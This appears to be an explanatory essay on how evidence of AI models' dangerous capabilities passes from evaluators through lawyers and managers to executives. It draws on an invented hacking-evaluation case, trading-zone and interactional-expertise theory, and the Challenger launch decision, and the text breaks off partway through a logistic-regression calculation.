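# How safety-critical knowledge passes between engineers, lawyers and executives inside AI developers

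## How evidence about a model's risks reaches the people who decide

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large AI models, test them for dangerous abilities, and then decide whether and how to release them. Different people do the testing and the deciding. An engineer may spend weeks finding out that a model can break into computer networks. An executive then decides whether to delay the launch, add safeguards or tell a government, often after hearing about the problem from someone other than the engineer.

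The engineer has a risk signal, which is evidence that a system may cause harm, together with how sure its finders are and how urgent they think it is. The decision-maker is the person or body with authority to release, restrict, delay or report. Before the evidence reaches the decision-maker, managers, lawyers and policy staff shorten it, reword it and sort it into categories. Space agencies and carmakers have had the same arrangement for much longer, and some of their failures are documented in detail.

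### Who does what

Most evidence about a model starts as an evaluation, a test of what the model can do or how it behaves, run to inform a decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's April 2025 policy on severe risks, provides for two sorts. Scalable evaluations run automatically and measure a proxy, say the share of hacking exercises that the model completes. Staff fix an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. Deep dives are slower and check what the automated tests found: experts attack the model by hand, or biologists run a laboratory study. Evaluators try to draw out as much as a determined attacker could, using a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to get work out of a model after its release.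 A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. (OpenAI was rewriting this policy by August 2026, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported.)

Misuse reviewers read conversations that automated filters or other users have flagged, and they decide whether to close an account or take the matter to someone senior. Their evidence concerns one person's behaviour, and it may be urgent.

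Lawyers advise on what the company must report, to whom and by when. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which describes how the company meets Californian and European law, makes the legal function responsible for updating the framework. When something goes wrong with a model, staff first triage and investigate the incident, and the company analyses whether the law requires it to tell an authority. Policy and communications staff handle what the company tells governments, journalists and customers. The main public document is the system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, which the developer publishes when it releases the model.

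At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes every final decision, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or designee appoints the group's members to one-year terms and can act without the group, so it cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse decisions.

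Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), in-house experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues review it for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then receive the report and the criticism together, so that dissent has a formal route to them. The board and the Long Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on the board, receive both after the decision. They must approve the report themselves only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rival systems pose anyway.

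At other companies, the reporting lines are harder to trace. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, found that published policies sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide, and that it was unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release independently of the executives. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the chipmaker NVIDIA 10 percent for its system of reporting risk to senior management and the board, based on a brief remark about keeping "correct stakeholders" informed. Such grades measure published policy, which may differ from practice. A company may pass warnings upward effectively without having published how, or have a good procedure that nobody follows.

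### What each group asks

Engineers learn to ask what is true and how sure they can be. A lawyer reading the same page asks what duty or liability follows, such as whether a finding starts a reporting deadline or how a sentence would sound to a jury. An executive wants to know the options and the downsides of each.

These are all sensible questions, but people can mistake the answer to one for the answer to another. An executive who is told "we have no legal duty to report this" may hear "this is not serious". An engineer who writes "we found no evidence of the ability" may mean that the test was too weak to find any, while everyone else concludes that the model is safe. The historian Peter Galison calls a setting like this a trading zone, where groups with different languages and aims share a task without agreeing on what it all means. It works better when some of those present have interactional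 expertise, which means they can talk about a field as its members do without being able to do the work.

### One test result on its way up

In an invented example, an evaluator has a new model try to break into 40 simulated company networks, ten times each. It succeeds in 72 of the 400 attempts, or 18 percent, below the indicative threshold of 25 percent. But the transcripts show that in 60 of the failed attempts, the model was still making progress when time ran out. The evaluator reruns ten of these with a longer limit, and six succeed. If the same share of all 60 would have succeeded, the real score is 108 out of 400, or 27 percent, which is above the threshold. With only ten reruns, though, the statistically plausible range for the score is about 22 to 31 percent.

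The evaluator writes a four-page summary. It leaves out the 400 transcripts, which nobody more senior has time to read, and the list of compromised networks. It includes the 18 and 27 percent figures, the range, and the evaluator's judgement that the model is probably over the threshold and that two weeks of reruns would settle the question.

A manager then compiles a dozen such write-ups into one report for the safety committee. The hacking result gets a single line, which gives the score as 18 percent against a threshold of 25 and notes that some runs hit the time limit. The committee, which has eleven other results to review, concludes that the model has not crossed the threshold and recommends release, with further testing afterwards. The chief executive sees a slide with a row of green cells, asks whether anything is outstanding, hears that some follow-up work on cyber remains, and approves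 the release. A week later, the company reports in the system card that the model scored below its threshold.

Nobody in this story lied, and each person could justify what they wrote based on the document they had. Yet the evaluator believed the model was probably over the threshold, and the chief executive believed it was under. One more sentence on the slide would have corrected this: "Evaluators think the true score is probably above the threshold, and two weeks of reruns would show whether it is." That sentence also leaves out nearly everything the evaluator knew, but a chief executive could decide responsibly with it.

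Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehoods" for useful simplifications of this kind, which are not literally accurate but are true enough for the decision in hand. In their approach, the decision-maker records whether they understand each part of the safety argument and whether the decision depends on it. An executive doesn't need to know how the simulated networks work if only the score matters. But the decision does depend on the time limit, so an executive who doesn't understand it has to learn what it means, state why someone else's understanding of it deserves trust, or hold off deciding.

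The same paper warns that a document may seem coherent only because someone has left out awkward facts or the views of dissenting experts. Its method is still a proposal. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues applied it to a fictional robotics company and to a published argument that advanced AI would kill everyone. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but nobody had yet taken them.

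A green cell also hides how much doubt has accumulated in the evidence behind it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Such arguments tend to end in a yes or no. In a fragment with seven parts, all of which had to hold, 95 percent confidence in the whole required 99.3 percent confidence in every part, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. Confidence of 95 percent in each part would give only about 70 percent confidence in the whole. The calculation assumes that the doubts are independent, which they seldom are, and the paper recommends using such figures more to compare arguments than to reach absolute verdicts.

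It also advises telling executives that a harm has a 10 percent chance of happening, rather than a 90 percent chance of not happening. The evidence for this comes from medicine, where patients accept a drug more readily when they hear the second, more comforting version. It is reasonable to guess that executives respond the same way.

In the summer of 2026, the wording of a finding about a model's risks changed as it was reported. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after new evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the top level in its policy, in a forthcoming model called Astra. That statement described the evidence and allowed for a model well past the threshold. Eleven days later, the one-line summary of Constantin's news report said Astra had "neared" the threshold,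 which implies that it fell short. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the threshold.

Phrases like "cannot rule out" are hard to avoid when tests stop giving clear answers. Anthropic (2026) conceded in February, in the public log of changes to its policy, that concluding a model had not reached the threshold for automating AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Senior readers need to know whether a verdict rests on measurement or judgement, which the verdict alone does not show.

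### Five kinds of loss, and refusal

A risk signal can lose something on its way in five ways. The examples continue the invented case.

- Omission: someone leaves out a fact that bears on the decision. The manager drops the ten reruns.
- Softened wording: someone keeps the fact and weakens the language. "Can take over a company's network" becomes "shows improved security skills".
- Lost uncertainty: the finding travels without the doubt attached to it. "18 percent, probably too low" becomes "18 percent".
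- Reclassification: someone files the finding under a heading with milder consequences. The time limit goes down as a fault in the test, for the tools team to mend, instead of as a reason to doubt the model's score.
- Delay: the signal arrives whole but too late to affect the choice. The reruns finish three days after the launch.

Lost uncertainty cuts both ways, since a tentative worry can also harden into a certainty as it climbs.

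Developers have disclosed small gaps in their own testing and reporting. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release. The model card, its equivalent of a system card, did not mention them, though the omission was perhaps harmless. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best. But staff had included this caveat in the internal report on the model's capabilities, and the company judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

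None of the five covers the executive who receives the full warning, understands it and releases the model anyway. A better slide would not have changed that decision, which may have been a terrible one. The remedies also differ. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. This might restrain an executive who rejects a warning, but it would not help a chief executive who never heard about the time limit. The two situations look much the same from outside, because in both the company released the model despite its evaluators' concerns.

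Five questions, the same for every case, help to separate them:

1. What did people inside know, and how surely did they know it?
2. In what form did the knowledge travel?
3. Who changed it on the way?
4. What did the decision-maker receive?
5. What followed?

What the decision-maker took in is usually the hardest thing to establish. A surviving slide proves what somebody presented, but it is weak evidence of what anyone in the room understood. Later events also need careful interpretation, because a disaster does not prove that the earlier warning was clear.

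### What the records can show

Court filings are often the richest source, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over dated emails and drafts. They are also partisan. A complaint contains one side's allegations, and a witness's sworn account is testimony. Neither is a finding unless a court adopts it as one, and a settlement usually prevents that. Attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice from disclosure, often keeps the lawyers' side of the exchange out of the filings.

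Investigators can interview people on every side of a decision and compare their accounts with the documents. Who appointed them affects what they investigate and whether their findings are published. A public commission can usually publish even if the organisation objects, whereas a law firm hired by the company investigates questions the company has agreed to and may let the company decide whether to publish.

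Companies also publish their own accounts in system cards, policies and incident reviews. These contain technical detail that no outsider could supply, but the company chooses what to include, and it has the most to lose. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise the results it publishes. Anthropic commits to acknowledging each redaction and to showing the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading.

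Press reports can reveal what companies leave out, but they often rely on sources whom readers cannot assess. In August 2026, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times story that OpenAI had in July disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks, then added the company's reply that the team remained. Both accounts may describe the same reorganisation, and outsiders cannot tell which is fairer.

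The available cases lean towards failures that ended in court. People sue after harm, so court files omit warnings that prevented it, as well as ignored warnings that proved mistaken. The files can therefore show in detail how a warning gets lost, but not how often this happens. They also make the one memo that turned out to be right stand out, when it may have looked like a hundred others on the day it was sent. Companies' own accounts have the opposite bias, since a developer has every reason to publicise the occasions when a test result made it hold back, and outsiders cannot read the internal emails from those occasions.

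## Wartime radar and gravitational-wave physics: how specialists learn to work together

While court files mostly record failed cooperation, historians and sociologists of science have paid more attention to successful cooperation, especially in physics, where people who could barely follow one another's reasoning have built complicated machines together.

### Room 4-133

Late in 1940, a small group of physicists and engineers moved into room 4-133 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to build radar around a new British device that produced microwaves. They became the Radiation Laboratory, or Rad Lab, which employed 3,900 people by the end of the war. The physicists and engineers had little in common beyond wanting radar quickly, but the engineers needed the physicists' theory to make effective microwave circuits, and the physicists needed the engineers' experience to design the equipment.

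The room was laid out like a radar set, with a place for each of the set's five main parts. Galison's *Trading Zone* reconstructs the seating from surviving plans. An electrical engineer sat next to a physicist who had studied cosmic rays, and an engineer who used to record sound for a film studio shared the display corner with two physicists. One physicist argued at the time for mixing people this way, arguing that seminars seldom went into enough detail to be useful and written reports were "either too detailed or simply unread".

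The work of Julian Schwinger, a theorist who later won a Nobel Prize, shows most clearly what theorists and engineers exchanged. Ordinary circuit theory fails for microwaves because the waves are about as long as the components, so the energy radiates away. Schwinger's group began with Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, which describe the field at every point inside a piece of equipment. As the war went on, Schwinger adopted an engineers' technique called the equivalent circuit. An engineer might treat a loudspeaker as a few simple electrical components that gave the same output for the same input, and do algebra on those. Schwinger worked out equivalent circuits for the pipes and cavities of a microwave set, which engineers could then use in their usual calculations.

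An equivalent circuit leaves out nearly everything a physicist knows about the field near a junction but keeps the voltages and currents farther away, which engineers measure. Schwinger knew what to keep because he knew how the engineers would use the answer. The one-line hacking result in the invented case was just as drastic a simplification, but it left out the time limit, on which the decision depended.

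The engineers also influenced the physicists. After the war, Schwinger drew on the engineers' habit of ignoring whatever did not affect the output when he worked on renormalisation, a method for getting finite predictions from the quantum theory of electrons and light.

### Jargon, pidgin and creole

Galison took the idea of trade from anthropology. In the Cauca Valley in Colombia, some peasants would hide a banknote in their hand while a priest baptised a child. They believed that the note received the baptism and would later return to its owner with other notes from the shopkeeper's till. The landowner who ran the shop saw it as ordinary money. The peasants and the landowner could still buy and sell eggs, because people can trade if they agree about the exchange, even if they differ completely about what they are exchanging.

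People who regularly trade with each other develop a contact language, and Galison distinguishes three stages in its development. The first, a jargon, is a handful of shared terms. Galison (2010), in *Trading with the Enemy*, gives an extreme example from 1990, when mathematicians and string theorists (physicists who model particles as tiny strings) both counted the same type of curve on the same surface. The physicists got 317,206,375 and the mathematicians 2,682,549,425. Neither group understood the other's method, but both could see that the answers conflicted. The mathematicians then found a mistake in their computer program, and their corrected answer matched the physicists'. That one shared number led to joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes.

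A pidgin combines parts of at least two languages, with a reduced vocabulary and simpler grammar, and nobody speaks it as a first language. In the 1960s, the theorists James Bjorken and Sidney Drell wrote a two-volume textbook. The first volume, aimed at experimenters, gave rules for calculating particle collisions, and the second contained most of the proofs. Readers of the first could work out how likely a collision was without knowing why the rules held. The central symbol meant different things in the two volumes, but both led to the same predictions of how particles scatter.

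A creole is a pidgin rich enough for people to grow up speaking it. Biochemistry is the standard scientific example. Microwave electronics became another once students could learn the Rad Lab's know-how directly through courses. Many contact languages never become creoles, and some of the Korean-English pidgins of the early 1950s vanished when the fighting stopped.

The vocabulary of an AI developer's safety framework, which includes terms like "threshold" and "safeguard", is probably somewhere between a jargon and a pidgin. A lawyer can use every term correctly without being able to tell a strong test from a weak one.

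Groups can also cooperate around a thing instead of a language. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term "boundary object" in 1989 in a study of a zoology museum at Berkeley, for which amateurs collected Californian plants and animals. Professionals in different fields used the same specimens for different purposes. Galison distinguishes these objects from a language by comparing a collection of specimens to a list of words without rules for combining them. Two groups can consult a boundary object for years without learning to say anything new to each other, while an engineer and a lawyer who share a pidgin can at least ask a question that neither has asked before.

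### Learning to talk physics

Even a good pidgin leaves out most of what each side knows. The sociologist Harry Collins became interested in people who learn the full language of a specialism without learning to do the work. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) places this ability, which it calls interactional expertise, between book knowledge and practical skill. People acquire it through long conversation with practitioners. American Scientist (2008) summarises contributory expertise as enough skill and tacit knowledge to take full part in an activity. Tacit knowledge is the know-how that practitioners have but can't fully write down.

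Collins had done this himself among the physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reprints part of an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the American detector project. LIGO had tested a prototype with arms 40 metres long and was about to rely on instruments with arms of four kilometres. Barish said that the prototype was already quiet enough, since it could measure movements of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, and that arms a hundred times longer would supply the rest of the sensitivity.

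Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, an arrangement that puts more light into the instrument. It had not, though the big detectors would need it. Collins then asked whether some noise might appear only with power recycling. "Of course," said Barish, who distinguished dull technical noise, which hard work would remove, from fundamental noise, which would have been serious. Collins could not have built or run the detector, but the questions exposed an assumption in the step from test to real use. Decision-makers need to be able to do the same with a model's test results.

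Collins did not win the argument, and he did not claim a right to win it. He wrote that "nothing turns on what I think", whereas Barish had to take responsibility for the decision.

### The imitation game

Collins, Robert Evans and colleagues tested whether such fluency was real by adapting Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge with the expertise in question types questions to two hidden respondents, one who shares that expertise and one who only pretends to. If the judge can't tell them apart, the pretender has mastered the language.

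The first experiments compared colour-blind people with people who lack perfect pitch (the ability to name a musical note on hearing it). Colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about colour, while people without perfect pitch seldom meet anyone who has it. If fluency comes from conversation, colour-blind people should be able to pass as having normal colour vision, and people without perfect pitch should fail to pass as having it. Both predictions held, according to the summary of the 2006 paper in Cardiff University's *Publications*. Neither group could perceive what it was describing, so conversation is the most likely reason for the difference.

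For the physics test, a gravitational-wave physicist set a series of short questions, which Collins and a real physicist answered. Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues (2013) report in *Integrating ethicists and social scientists into cutting edge research and technological development* that the judges picked Collins as the physicist slightly more often than they picked the real one. Perfect fluency should produce a rough tie, so this result does not make Collins the better physicist.

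However, the conditions made the test easier to pass. The organisers banned mathematical questions, excluded personal ones such as who had supervised a respondent's doctorate, and edited the answers to remove telltale differences in style. The test also involved only one unusual person, who had by then spent nearly a decade in the field. Most of the researchers' other results compare the pass rates of whole groups. Collins and Evans point out that such comparisons cannot be used to certify an individual.

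They went on to propose that someone who has learned only by talking can match a full practitioner in any test that involves language alone. They did not quite believe this themselves and tested people blind from a very early age to find where the hypothesis failed, but to their surprise it held. They have since said that it needs modifying, because some conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops.

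### What managers bring from elsewhere

Directors of large scientific projects have to make technical decisions in fields where they have never done research, and the researchers have to respect those decisions. Collins and Gary Sanders interviewed two such directors to find out how this is possible. According to Cardiff University's summary, they concluded that the directors used interactional expertise together with referred expertise, which is experience gained in one field and applied to another. A manager who has run one large instrument project may recognise an optimistic schedule in the next, even if the physics is unfamiliar.

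Two interviews are weak evidence for a theory of management, and the authors said only that the analysis "might be applicable" more generally. Collins and Evans later wrote that it was unclear whether such managers should count as interactional experts or as contributory experts drawing on referred expertise, and that it did not seem to matter much. The distinction may matter in an AI company, though. An executive who has shipped software for twenty years has plenty of referred expertise, but some of it could mislead them. For example, they may be used to patching programs after release, but a developer can't recall a model whose weights it has published.

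### Willing and forced trade

Collins, Evans and Michael Gorman built these ideas into a general scheme, first published in 2007, that classifies cooperation by how much coercion it involves and whether the groups end up merging.

| | The groups merge | The groups stay distinct |
|---|---|---|
| Willing | A new common language develops, as in biochemistry | Each shares a part of its world, through a boundary object or by learning to talk the other's language |
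| Forced | One group's language and ways replace the other's | One group carries out orders that it need not understand, like galley slaves |

In *Trading zones revisited*, Collins, Evans and Gorman (2017) added several ways for specialists in different fields to work together. A group can send an ambassador to live among another group and later represent that group's way of thinking at home. Gravitational-wave physicists did this with astronomers, who needed alerts to point their telescopes in time. In 2016 one physicist told colleagues by email that the astronomers "would prefer we send out more triggers than less". A group can also recruit someone from the other field, who brings expertise from that field ("referred expertise").

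Or it can order a deliverable. A contractor can install a seismometer to specification without knowing that physicists will use it to discard data spoiled by ground tremors. The authors found this approach limiting when they hired a software firm to program their imitation games. They expected the firm to adapt as it came to understand the research, but it did only what they had specified in advance and charged extra for changes. They eventually employed their own programmer, who joined the research team. They advise absorbing expertise into the team instead of buying it whenever nobody can say at the outset exactly what will be needed.

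Suppose that the evaluator from the invented hacking case meets the company's general counsel and chief executive a week before the launch. Counsel has asked for "the score and the threshold, by Thursday", and the evaluator has supplied a deliverable containing both, a score of 18 percent and a threshold of 25 percent. Counsel can put the figures into a memo on whether the company must report to a regulator, and the evaluator need never learn what they were for. The deliverable omits the time limit because nobody asked about it.

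The evaluator, counsel and the chief executive meet over a bar chart of the result. The chart works as a boundary object, something that people from different fields can use together while each interprets it differently. The evaluator sees an estimate that is probably too low, counsel sees the answer to whether a legal duty arises, and the chief executive sees a reason to keep the launch date. They can all agree that the chart is accurate and still leave with different ideas of what they agreed on.

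Suppose that counsel has sat in on the evaluators' weekly meetings for a year. Counsel still can't run a test, but knows to ask how many of the failed attempts were making progress when time ran out. That question leads to a discussion of the reruns. If the evaluator were not at the meeting, counsel could act as ambassador and warn that the testing team would not endorse the 18 percent figure. The chief executive, who once ran a hardware testing department, might apply that experience as referred expertise and distrust any test cut off by a time limit.

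The chief executive also set the launch date and can dismiss either of the others. Even a friendly meeting is therefore partly of the forced kind, and an evaluator who senses this may hand over the two figures and say nothing more. The 2007 scheme allows for such mixtures, since one kind of trading zone can sit inside another, and a collaboration can change from one kind to another.

### Does fluency show good judgement?

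In *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise*, the reviewer objected to the ban on mathematics in the book's test of expertise. Collins had argued that physicists mostly do without mathematics in meetings and when assessing proposals, but an experimental gravitational-wave physicist told the reviewer that it was central to the work. The reviewer also thought that a physicist from another field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist who could pass the test, because experience with data and instruments counts for more than knowing what specialists find important.

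Collins and Evans partly answer this by saying that fluency alone does not usually entitle anyone to decide. But they also hold that understanding gained through talk can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. The imitation game doesn't show that, because its judges assessed answers to questions, and nobody had to make a decision and live with the result. If a company's lawyers passed such a test, that would be evidence that they can understand the evaluators, but much weaker evidence that they would know when to overrule them.

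Reading without conversation is even riskier. President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa read scientific papers on the toxicity of the drug AZT and then barred public hospitals from using it to prevent mother-to-child transmission of HIV. A few mavericks thought the drug too dangerous, but most scientists in the field accepted that it worked. Collins and Evans suggest that one mark of interactional expertise is knowing which publications specialists take seriously, which is hard to learn from the publications themselves. An executive who studies a technical report alone has the same difficulty, even if the report is good.

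### Too wide or too narrow?

The philosophers Selinger and Mix (2004) argued in *On interactional expertise* that the category was too wide, because it gave the knowledge of activists, sociologists, journalists and some science administrators equal standing and so risked losing its value. Two other philosophers, Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), argued in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise* that the imitation game made the category too narrow. They said the game rewards people for sounding like existing experts, when an outsider may be useful for having a different perspective. They preferred the looser 2002 definition, under which an interactional expert knows enough to "interact interestingly" with specialists.

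Collins and Evans replied that they had never made passing the game a requirement. They also feared an "interactional expertise lite" that anyone with strong views could claim. Their test case was the parents who blamed the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine for their children's autism. These parents were deeply engaged, but that did not give them expertise in vaccine safety. At a minimum, Collins and Evans would ask how long someone had spent talking with the specialists. But they have themselves widened the concept to cover how men and women understand each other's lives, and they admit that it now risks covering nearly all of language.

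For practical purposes, Plaisance and Kennedy seem to have the better case, because modest fluency can be useful. Gorman, a psychologist, and a materials scientist jointly advised a materials science student for parts of two years. Gorman and colleagues rated the expertise he gained "almost certainly well below" Collins's, but it was enough for him to ask sensible questions about which experiments to run. Shannon Conley, a political scientist, joined a genetics laboratory for three months. Its members at first suspected her of looking for damaging information about them. She won them over partly by learning to copy DNA so well that her mentor photographed the result as a model for others. An evaluation team may be similarly suspicious of a lawyer who attends its meetings, and would have more reason to be.

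### Trade between unequals

The word "trade" suggests willing partners of similar standing, and Galison responds to the objection that the theory ignores power. He points to the Rad Lab, where the physicists had more prestige and controlled the programme, but the engineers' methods still changed the physicists' theory. Some linguists think that when groups of unequal power meet, the weaker group often supplies the grammar and the stronger group the vocabulary. Galison suspects that something similar happened with radar, with the physicists supplying the terms and the engineers the ways of calculating. If AI companies follow the same pattern, evaluators will shape how people reason about a model's risks, but they will have to put their warnings in the words of lawyers and executives.

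Galison's cases mostly involve scientists and engineers. When asked at a 2007 talk about languages between engineers and business people, he said there had been "a little work" on the subject and that it was very important, according to notes in Joho the Blog's *Berkman Lunch* (2007). Researchers have since studied cooperation between professions inside AI companies. Galison also left open why some disputes move forward once the parties find a limited common language, while others do not.

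Radar was an easy case in one respect, because physicists and engineers both wanted the set to work and a misunderstanding between them would soon have shown up in how it performed. At an AI developer, an evaluator may want a delay that the chief executive is determined to avoid, and a model released because of a misunderstanding can run for months before anyone finds out.

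## NASA's Challenger and Columbia: engineers' warnings in charts and slides

NASA lost two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and seven astronauts died each time. In both cases, engineers had noticed signs of the fault that destroyed the shuttle and had warned managers while there was still time to act. Public inquiries later interviewed the people involved and published many of their charts, slides and emails, so outsiders can follow the two warnings almost hour by hour.

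### Damage that became acceptable

A shuttle took off with a booster rocket on each side. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters in segments. Two thin rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint. At ignition, the pressure inside forced the joint slightly open, and the rings had to move into the gap within a fraction of a second. Hot gas that got past both of them could burn through the wall of the booster.

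The designers expected the gas never to touch the rings. It eroded one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and caused more damage on later flights. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, found that NASA and Thiokol responded by raising the amount of damage they would accept. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, imposed a launch constraint in July 1985 and then waived it six times in a row. A launch constraint is a formal bar on flying until everyone agrees that a problem is under control.

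Some engineers were alarmed by then. In October, Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, began a report on the search for a repair with the word "HELP!" But in December a colleague, Brian Russell, proposed closing the erosion problem in NASA's tracking system, although nobody had solved it. Russell told the Commission he did this "because I was asked to do it." Marshall staff recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that they did so by mistake, and that the constraint therefore never came up at Challenger's readiness review.

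### The night before the launch

NASA planned to launch Challenger on the morning of 28 January 1986, when forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C). The rings had never flown at less than 53°F (12°C), their calculated temperature at a launch in January 1985. After that launch, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, found that gas had passed the first ring and blackened the grease behind it. Boisjoly and several colleagues were convinced that cold made the rubber harder and slower to seal. They were much less sure how cold was too cold, because they had few measurements.

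Their warning had to pass through Marshall's project managers, Mulloy and Stanley Reinartz, to reach the decision-makers. These were Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters.

The engineers raised their concern in a conference call at 5:45 pm. Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, heard a recommendation to delay the launch and suggested alerting Aldrich. Reinartz heard only "some questions and issues which required looking into", and told the Rogers Commission that he himself had decided not to involve Aldrich.

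Three hours later, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a second call, with faxed copies of Thiokol's charts. Boisjoly explained that sealing the joint with cold rubber would be like pushing a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack. Boisjoly couldn't quantify the concern when asked, and said only that the launch would move "away from goodness in the current data base". Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, then presented the conclusion that the shuttle should not launch with the rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who gave Marshall the company's formal recommendations, supported it.

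Marshall's managers were unhappy with the recommendation. George Hardy, a senior engineer there, said he was "appalled" by it but would not launch if Thiokol objected. Witnesses in Florida remembered Mulloy asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy testified that he may have used some of those words, and argued that the eve of a launch was a bad time to invent a temperature limit.

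Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer, and Thiokol muted its line for half an hour. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, walked to the managers' end of the table and tried to sketch the problem again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both gave up when they felt nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, the senior executive in the room, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager agreed to recommend launching.

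Lund later told the Commission that Thiokol usually had to convince Marshall that a booster was ready to fly. That evening, he said, Marshall's questions had led the managers to look for proof that it would fail, and they had none. Mason testified that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him. The Commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position at Marshall's urging and against its engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer".

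The page that Kilminster read out and then faxed to NASA included much of the engineers' physics. In it, he acknowledged that colder rings would be harder and take longer to seat, but he called the temperature data inconclusive and recommended launching. He put the technical points under the words "engineering assessment" and gave no hint that engineers had opposed the decision. When Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke.

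### What the launch officials heard

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, kept arguing for a delay after the call. He told Mulloy and Reinartz that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. Around midnight, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships, which were struggling in rough seas, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy said they left the O-rings out because the contractor and Marshall had settled the matter at their own level and no launch rule had been broken.

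At five in the morning, they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that everyone had resolved it. Lucas was not part of the launch chain and passed nothing on. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas was certain that NASA would have waited until the temperature reached 53°F if the three men had known. People tend to say such things after a disaster, but the Commission also judged it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

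A second warning reached NASA in a weaker form. Ice had covered the launch tower overnight. Rocco Petrone, who ran the shuttle division at Rockwell, the orbiter's builder, told two deputies to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch. At the morning meeting, one of them said that "Rockwell cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich took this to mean a small extra risk that nobody could quantify. The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and NASA's response inadequate, though the ice did not cause the accident.

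The ice inspection crew also measured the boosters' surface temperature with an infrared thermometer, which read about 8°F (−13°C) near the bottom of the right booster, close to the joint that was about to fail. No launch rule covered the surface temperature of a booster, so the crew did not report the reading. Capability thresholds could have the same effect at an AI developer, because staff may not know where to send a finding that no threshold covers.

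Challenger took off at 11:38 am. Gas leaked through the joint almost at once, and 73 seconds later the shuttle broke apart.

### The flights missing from the comparison

The Rogers Commission found that when the managers looked for a link between cold and ring damage, they compared only the flights with damage. Simonoff (1999) lists the ring temperatures for 23 earlier flights. Seven had damage, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest and warmest of the seven each had two damaged rings, and the others had one. Anyone looking only at those seven would reasonably conclude that temperature hardly mattered.

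The 16 flights without damage change the picture, because every one of them took place at 66°F or above.

| Ring temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage | Share with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 66–81°F | 3 | 16 | 16% |

If temperature had no effect, the seven damaged flights would fall at random among the 23. The probability that they would include all four of the coldest flights is 7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20, or 1 in 253. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line at 65°F was chosen after seeing the results. Published versions of the data also differ slightly, though not enough to remove the pattern. The Commission counted 20 warm flights instead of 19, and the University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* suggests that two textbooks were counting slightly different things.

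To estimate the danger at lower temperatures, statisticians can use logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no outcomes. For Simonoff's figures, the curve that fits best gives the chance *p* that any one ring suffers damage at a temperature of *T* degrees Fahrenheit:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*T*

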